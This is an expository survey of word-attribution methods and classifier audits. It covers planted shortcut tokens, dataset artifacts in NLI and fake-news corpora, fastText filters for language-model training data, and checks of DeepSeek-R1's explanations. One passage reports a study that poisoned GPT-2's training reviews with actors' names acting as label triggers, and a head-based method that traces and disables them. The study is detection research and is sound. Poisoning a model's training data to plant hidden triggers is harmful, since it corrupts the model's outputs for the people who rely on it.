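They trained LSTM and BERT classifiers on SST, IMDB and a set of toxic comments, with 20% extra texts containing the shortcut. On new texts with the shortcut, the classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained without it scored 50%. The planted tokens therefore had to be what the models relied on. A good attribution method should rank them first. This is the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked words (one word for the first shortcut, two for the others) on IMDB:

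| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
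| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

A method that works well on one model can do poorly on another. Gradient length did best on BERT but gives every word the same score on NBOW. Gradient times input is exact on NBOW but was among the worst methods on BERT. The choice of baseline also affected the results on BERT, where changing it from the zero vector to the mask token's vector raised the precision of integrated gradients from 0.59 to 0.99 for the single token.

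Every method found the single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but gradient length typically found only one token of each two-token shortcut. Bastings and colleagues therefore advise testing a method on the kind of shortcut one suspects, with the same model and a similar dataset. They trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

An NBOW2 model could learn the single-token shortcut, and the word contributions would show that it had, but it could never learn the ordered-pair shortcut because both orders have the same bag of words. Its explanations are reliable partly because the model can learn fewer kinds of patterns.

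These shortcuts are an extreme case because they use artificial tokens that completely determine the label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names instead. They trained GPT-2 on IMDB reviews after altering about 0.3% of them, inserting one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones. Adding the name from the negative reviews to positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%, and adding the name from the positive reviews to negative test reviews cut it from 69.9% to 33.4%. When they inserted names into 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name.

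They traced the effect through the network and found that a few attention heads (parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights) responded to the names and pushed the prediction towards a label. They measured a head's push as the dot product of its output with the difference between the output vectors of the two label tokens. This is the same calculation as the dot product with the class direction u in NBOW, applied to parts of a network instead of words. It works because a transformer's final vector is also a sum, ignoring a rescaling step. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, then traces each head's push back to words in the text. They report that it detects shortcuts effectively, and that switching off the responsible heads greatly weakens the shortcut while barely affecting the rest of the classification.

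### Weights against SHAP inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) extends the comparison between built-in weights and post-hoc scores to the internal vectors of a language model. It examines a linear classifier that takes features instead of words as inputs. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts these features from the vectors. The paper tests whether each score predicts the effect of artificially changing 116 of the features.

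The classifier's own weights predicted the direction of the effect fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP's correlation with the direction was −0.05, no better than chance, but it partly predicted the size of the effect (0.26). Integrated gradients gave the same figures as SHAP, as expected for a linear model. With a small neural network in place of the linear classifier, SHAP's correlation with the size was 0.28, and no method predicted the direction.

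The near-zero result for direction may come from averaging SHAP values over the dataset. If the baseline is the average of the data, a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. These differences cancel out over the dataset, so the averaged SHAP value loses the weight's sign. SHAP was designed to explain single decisions, and the weight better summarizes a feature's general effect. But a correlation of 0.41 is modest, so even a linear classifier's weights are only a rough guide to the effect of intervening in the underlying model.

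Some recent comparisons test less than this. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares integrated gradients, SHAP and attention on a smaller version of BERT. It assesses faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction, which is close to measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Cost and choice of method

An NBOW2 model's word contributions take no extra computation, because the model already computes them when it makes a prediction. A gradient takes one additional backward pass, and deleting each word in turn from a text of n words takes n more predictions. Integrated gradients computes a gradient at every step, and Bastings and colleagues found little benefit in using 1,000 steps rather than 100. LIME improved noticeably between 100 and 1,000 perturbed copies of the text but hardly at all between 1,000 and 3,000.

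Exact Shapley values require a prediction for every subset of the words, which is about a million predictions for a 20-word sentence and 10^60 for a 200-word review. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. Beyond that, programs such as KernelSHAP sample the subsets and fit a linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does, but they weight the subsets so that the fit would give the exact values if the sample included every subset. There are faster exact algorithms for decision trees.

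The number of predictions matters most for large models. The fine-tuned language model in the earlier comparison with naive Bayes took 42 milliseconds per news story, so one LIME explanation with 5,000 copies would take about three and a half minutes. The 27-billion-parameter model took 13 seconds per story, so the same explanation would take about 18 hours.

For a classifier that adds up one term per word or phrase, such as NBOW2, fastText or a linear model on tf-idf values, the built-in contributions are the better choice because they are exact and reproducible. Researchers often run post-hoc methods on such models anyway. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) apply SHAP and LIME to logistic regression on tf-idf values to explain hate speech detection in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. They focus on how to display the results, since the standard plots garbled 82%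 to 98% of the characters in these scripts, but they could have taken the scores directly from the model. Word deletion is still useful for showing how the prediction would change if someone edited the text.

However, a linear output layer is not enough to show how much each word contributed. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, classified 42,000 descriptions of medical devices by risk and recommend logistic regression because it is fast and clearly interpretable. But the inputs to their logistic regression were the 768 entries of a vector from BERT, so each coefficient applies to an entry with no obvious meaning. Finding out whether "implantable" had raised the predicted risk would require a post-hoc method to trace the word's effect through BERT.

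The same is true of any model that mixes words before scoring them, including LSTMs, transformers and even the deep averaging network. A post-hoc method is also the only option for people who can query a model but not inspect it. They can use deletion, LIME or KernelSHAP, which need only the model's outputs, but they can't use gradients.

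## What word weights reveal about datasets and working classifiers

A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, whether or not that has anything to do with the task. Word scores are a cheap way to find out what it learned. A simple audit has five steps:

1. Train a bag-of-words model and measure its accuracy on held-out texts.
2. Rank the words by signed score. For a linear classifier this is the coefficient. For NBOW2 it is α_w(u·v_w).
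3. Ask whether someone doing the task properly would use the top words for each class.
4. Remove the suspicious words, along with whatever put them there, such as an email header.
5. Retrain and compare the accuracy, if possible on texts from another source as well.

The ranking should take frequency into account, because a word with a very high score matters little if it occurs in only one text out of 10,000. A strange word near the top does not always indicate the label by itself. Its weight may only correct for the weight of another word, as with "Gatsby" in the earlier example.

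The last step is the hardest to interpret. If accuracy barely falls, the suspicious words may have been harmless, or the classifier may now be using other words in their place.

### Header words in newsgroup messages

The best-known case is in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. They trained an SVM on part of 20 Newsgroups to tell messages in an atheism newsgroup from those in a Christianity one. It was 94% accurate on held-out messages. But when they used LIME to explain one of its predictions, the top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group.

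They compared this SVM with one trained on a cleaned version of the messages, from which researchers had removed many such words. They also tested both on web pages about atheism and Christianity:

| Training messages | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 57.3 |
| Cleaned | 88.6 | 69.0 |

Cleaning the data lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on the newsgroups and raised it by 11.7 on the web pages, so anyone choosing by held-out newsgroup accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Deleting only the headers would not have been enough, because the names of frequent posters also identify a newsgroup. One such name, "Henry", is among the top words for space in another SVM trained on this dataset.

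### Labels that half the input gives away

In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The task can't be done properly without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText on the hypotheses alone. It still got 67% of the labels right on SNLI, a widely used dataset, and about 53% on its successor, MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label gets about 35%.

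The cause was how crowd workers had written the hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to write one sentence that was true, one that might be true and one that was false. An easy way to contradict a description of people doing something is to write that they are sleeping, or that nobody is there. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "no" were among the words most typical of contradictions, while general words such as "outdoors" and "animal" were typical of implied sentences.

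Gururangan and colleagues ranked these words by how strongly they were associated with each label in the data, not by fastText's weights. The list therefore describes the dataset and only suggests what the classifier used. Frequency also matters, because a top-ranked word can be rare. "Nobody" topped the list for contradictions but occurred in only about 0.1% of them, compared with about 3% for "sleeping".

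### A fake-news corpus with 99% accuracy

In both of these cases, a few words make the problem easy to see. The problem is more widespread in the ISOT corpus, which Verma (2026) audited in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*. The corpus has 21,417 real news articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers trained on it routinely reach 99% accuracy, although judging whether a story is true usually takes evidence from outside the text.

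Three giveaways were easy to find. The corpus lists a subject for each article, and no subject occurs in both classes. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. And with the usual random split, 19% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. Verma removed these, then deleted the words with the largest coefficients in a logistic regression on tf-idf values:

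| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject label only, no article text | 1.000 |
| Title and text, nothing removed | 0.994 |
| Agency name and duplicates removed | 0.981 |
| 100 highest-weighted words also removed | 0.960 |
| 1,000 highest-weighted words also removed | 0.926 |

The deleted words that pointed to real news included "said", "factbox" and the days of the week, which are typical of news-agency writing. Those that pointed to fake news included "video", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from web publishing. These words have little to do with whether a story is true, but there are too many like them for any list to cover, so the score stays high after the deletions. Training on only 543 articles was enough for an F1 of 0.933.

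Changing the source of the texts might settle the matter if deleting words cannot. Verma trained models on some of the subjects and tested them on the others. The share of fake articles differed between the two sets, which by itself affects F1, so Verma resampled the test set to the original proportion. The best linear model's F1 then fell from 0.991 to 0.943, while that of DistilBERT, a small transformer, fell from 0.999 to 0.689. Splitting the articles by date instead made almost no difference, presumably because publishers' styles hardly changed over the period.

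The models did far worse on LIAR, a separate collection of 1,267 short political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts. They scored a false statement higher than a true one only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None was as accurate as simply calling every statement true. The test changed the length of the texts as well as their source, since the statements average 18 words and the articles about 400. Even so, a model that had learned to recognise falsehood would be unlikely to do so badly.

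The full set of linear experiments took about twelve minutes on one processor. Anyone who publishes a text dataset could afford the same.

### Filters for language-model training data

Developers also use bag-of-words classifiers to choose training text for large language models. Most of this text comes from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, much of which is spam, menus and advertising. Developers train a classifier to tell a small set of good texts from ordinary web pages, then use it to score every page and keep the highest-scoring ones.

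Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared several such filters by training a language model on what each one kept. Their fastText filter learned from about 400,000 texts. Half were random web pages. The other half, the good examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and from highly rated posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect:

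| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| No quality filter | 27.5 |
| Asking a language model whether each page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keeping pages that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

The choice of good examples mattered more than the choice of method. With larger language models, the same kind of fastText filter scored 41.0 when the good examples were the instructions and ELI5 posts, but only 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%.

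The other reason for using fastText is that it needs less computation. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that a classifier based on a language model takes about 6,000 hours on GPUs to filter 15 trillion tokens, while fastText takes less than 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors. Other projects have reused the DataComp-LM filter. *GneissWeb* (2025), for example, combines it with a second fastText classifier of its own.

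### Reading a filter's weights

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, calculated the score u·v_w of each word in the DataComp-LM filter. These are some of the highest and lowest scores:

| Rewarded | Score | Penalised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | +672 | Comment | −466 |
| Answer: | +620 | Posted | −450 |
| assistant. | +567 | Post | −443 |
| Question: | +448 | Comments | −377 |
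| ELI5 | +419 | 2012 | −279 |

The scores look enormous because the model averages them. A 1,000-word page has about 2,000 words and word pairs, so a single "Why" adds only about 0.34 to the logit. FastText also treats capitals and punctuation as part of a word, so "Question:" has a positive score while "Questions" has a score of −239. The filter has learned to detect the layout of a question followed by an answer, more than questions as a topic.

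Several of these words would make an auditor suspicious because they indicate where the examples came from, as "Posting" did in the newsgroups. "ELI5" is the name of the forum that supplied some of the good examples, and "assistant." is typical of instructions written for chatbots. But the filter is meant to find pages that make a better language model, and it does. Shum and colleagues do not report retraining the filter without such words, which would show whether they help, do harm or make no difference.

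A filter that favors questions and answers could also let through pages containing the test questions themselves. Li and colleagues checked this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam and one of their tests. When they removed the matching questions and answers from the filtered data and trained again, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions don't seem to explain the filter's success on that exam.

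FastText adds an invisible end marker to every text and scores it like any other word. Because fastText averages these scores, the marker has more influence on short texts. A score of +200 would add about 1.0 to the logit of a 100-word page but only 0.1 to that of a 1,000-word page, so the filter would favour short pages regardless of their content. Shum and colleagues noticed this problem and set the marker's score to zero in their own filter. The pages that the DataComp-LM filter selects average 2,500 characters, compared with 3,500 for random pages. The marker may contribute to that difference, but it may also arise because typical answers are short.

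A list of word weights leaves out about half of the model. The filter also uses word pairs, but fastText makes unrelated pairs share slots, so a score can't be traced to a particular pair. Shum and colleagues found that leaving out the pairs changed a page's score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a change that small could affect whether the filter keeps a page close to the cutoff.

### From top words to the pages a filter keeps

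A list of top words is a poor guide to what a filter will keep. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and looked at what two popular filters selected. The DataComp-LM filter kept far more comment sections than FineWeb-Edu, a filter for educational text, even though "Comment" and "Comments" have some of its most negative scores. One likely reason is that "Comments" is often a heading or a link on a blog or news page, while the discussion itself looks a lot like an ELI5 thread. (Their category for comment sections includes discussion forums.)

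Shum and colleagues' own filter is an even clearer example. It is also a fastText model, and its good examples are pages where ranking six language models by prediction error gives the same order as ranking them by test results. Its top words include "MIT", "Math" and "MATLAB", and they describe the list as covering code, education and question answering. But their count of the selected pages shows that the share from the story site fanfiction.net rose from 0.12% to 0.74%, and the share from the erotica site Literotica from 0.06% to 0.45%. Nothing in the published top 50 words suggests this. Fiction probably scores high because it contains many common words with small positive weights, which are too small to put those words on the list.

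Wettig and colleagues also measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from favouring certain kinds of page. They copied each filter's mix of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each kind. This reproduced 84% of the improvement from the FineWeb-Edu filter but only 35% of that from DataComp-LM's fastText filter. Most of the fastText filter's benefit must therefore come from preferring some pages to others within the same topic and format, for reasons that are harder to name.

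This kind of filter can also badly misjudge individual pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a fastText filter trained in the same way that gave well-written news articles a 0% chance of being good and some meaningless text a 100% chance. The paper promotes a rival filter and does not count how often this happens, so it shows only that such errors exist. But its explanation for the news scores is convincing. Ordinary web pages include a lot of news, while the instructions and ELI5 posts include almost none, so the filter learns to treat news style as a sign of low quality.

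The same logic applies to every filter of this type. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) explain in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an ideal classifier of good texts against web pages ranks a page x by the ratio

p_good(x) / p_web(x)

where p_good(x) is the probability of the page among the good texts and p_web(x) its probability among web pages. Suppose page A has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, and page B has 0.01 and 0.005. Page B is ten times as typical of the good texts, but A has a ratio of 10 and B a ratio of 2, so the filter prefers A. Words work the same way. "Answer:" gets a high score because it is much rarer on the web than in the good examples, and a word that is common in both gets a score near zero however good the writing around it.

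Nait Saada and colleagues tested the effects of filtering with a logistic regression on sentence vectors instead of fastText. As they made the filter stricter, language models trained on the selected pages generally did better on an exam of school science questions. But with most sets of good texts, the models eventually became worse at predicting those texts, in some cases worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. A high score therefore means that a page differs from ordinary web pages in the same direction as the good examples do, which is a narrower property than quality.

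### A simple model as a stand-in for a larger one

Each of these weight lists describes the model it came from and, less directly, the data. The weights do not necessarily describe a larger model trained on the same data, because two models can learn different patterns from the same texts. In the earlier comparison of four classifiers, the important words of the SVM and the boosted trees had more in common with each other than with those of the neural networks.

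The fake-news audit comes close to this mistake. Verma concludes that DistilBERT picked up the publishers' house style even more strongly than the linear model did, which would explain why it did better on familiar subjects and worse on new ones. But the deletion tests covered only the linear model, so there is no evidence that DistilBERT relied on "said" or "getty images". It might have relied on punctuation, which was in its input but not in the linear model's. The test on new subjects shows that DistilBERT learned something that does not carry over, but identifying it would require an attribution method or deletion tests on DistilBERT itself.

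Training the small model to copy the large one helps less than one might expect. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, found a fine-tuned BERT model too slow for quality filtering and instead trained fastText on about 480,000 of BERT's decisions to keep or discard a page. On new pages, fastText agreed with BERT 94.4% of the time and was about 90 times as fast. FastText may be an excellent replacement for BERT, but the agreement figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a filter that kept every page would have agreed with BERT.

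The copy is a much weaker explanation of BERT, because two models can make the same predictions from different words, as with "waste" and "time". High agreement shows that the copy is a good guide to BERT's predictions on similar pages, but the words it scores highly may not be the ones BERT relies on.

A simple model can suggest a test for a larger one. Gururangan and colleagues collected the SNLI test questions that fastText got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis. Three larger models, which saw both sentences, got about 85% to 87% of all the questions right but only 69% to 73% of these. This result, which comes from running the larger models themselves, suggests that they also benefited from the giveaway words, though some of the questions may be harder for other reasons.

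### Checking a language model's explanations against word evidence

Language models can also explain their labels in words, but it is hard to tell whether the explanations are accurate. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) used linear classifiers as an outside reference. The language model DeepSeek-R1 labelled 25,000 IMDB reviews (96.5% accuracy), 7,458 AG News stories (84.7%) and 70,000 short WikiOntology descriptions of things such as films and companies (96.9%), and explained each label.

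Patil then trained a logistic regression and a linear SVM on tf-idf values for each task. For every text, the word contributions gave two lists: the words and word pairs that most supported a label, and those that counted most against it. The measure was the share of each list that turned up in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. With five entries per list and logistic regression as the reference, these were the averages:

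| Dataset | Supporting words, label correct | Supporting words, label wrong | Opposing words, label correct | Opposing words, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| AG News | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| IMDB | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

When the language model was right, its explanations included more of the supporting words and fewer of the opposing ones. This was also true with the SVM and with lists of three or seven entries.

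How surprising this is depends on which label the words support or oppose. Parts of the paper refer to DeepSeek-R1's predicted label, but the detailed description of the method uses the linear classifier's. If the method does use the linear classifier's label, it produces some of the pattern by itself. Suppose a review is positive, the linear classifier gets it right, and DeepSeek-R1 calls it negative. DeepSeek-R1's explanation will naturally cite a word like "awful", which the method counts as opposing evidence. The explanation would look misguided by this measure even if it described the model's reasons perfectly.

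Patil also tested whether the words mattered to DeepSeek-R1 by deleting them from the AG News stories and asking it to label the stories again. Accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words, 85.4% without a random list of the same kind, and 87.7% without the opposing words. The difference between the first two is small. Deleting the supporting words instead of the random ones made 276 correct answers wrong and 230 wrong answers correct. Accuracy without the supporting words was also about the same as on the full stories. DeepSeek-R1 evidently didn't need the words that were most useful to the linear classifier, probably because the rest of a news story usually makes its topic clear.

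The gain from deleting opposing words is larger, but it has a simple explanation. If those words are evidence against the linear classifier's answer, deleting them pushes DeepSeek-R1 towards that answer. Simple classifiers trained on AG News get around 90% right, more than DeepSeek-R1 did, so this should raise its accuracy.

The reference can therefore show that an explanation mentions words that are good evidence for a label in this dataset, but not that DeepSeek-R1 used them, as Patil acknowledges. Someone who saw only the story and the label could write an explanation that mentioned just as many of the right words without knowing anything about how the model chose the label. A low score wouldn't prove much either, because a language model can respond to tone or word order that a linear classifier cannot represent, and it can describe a word's meaning without repeating the word. The deletion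 test is more informative about DeepSeek-R1 because it changes the model's own input. A closer check on the explanations would be to delete the words each one cites and see whether the label changes.
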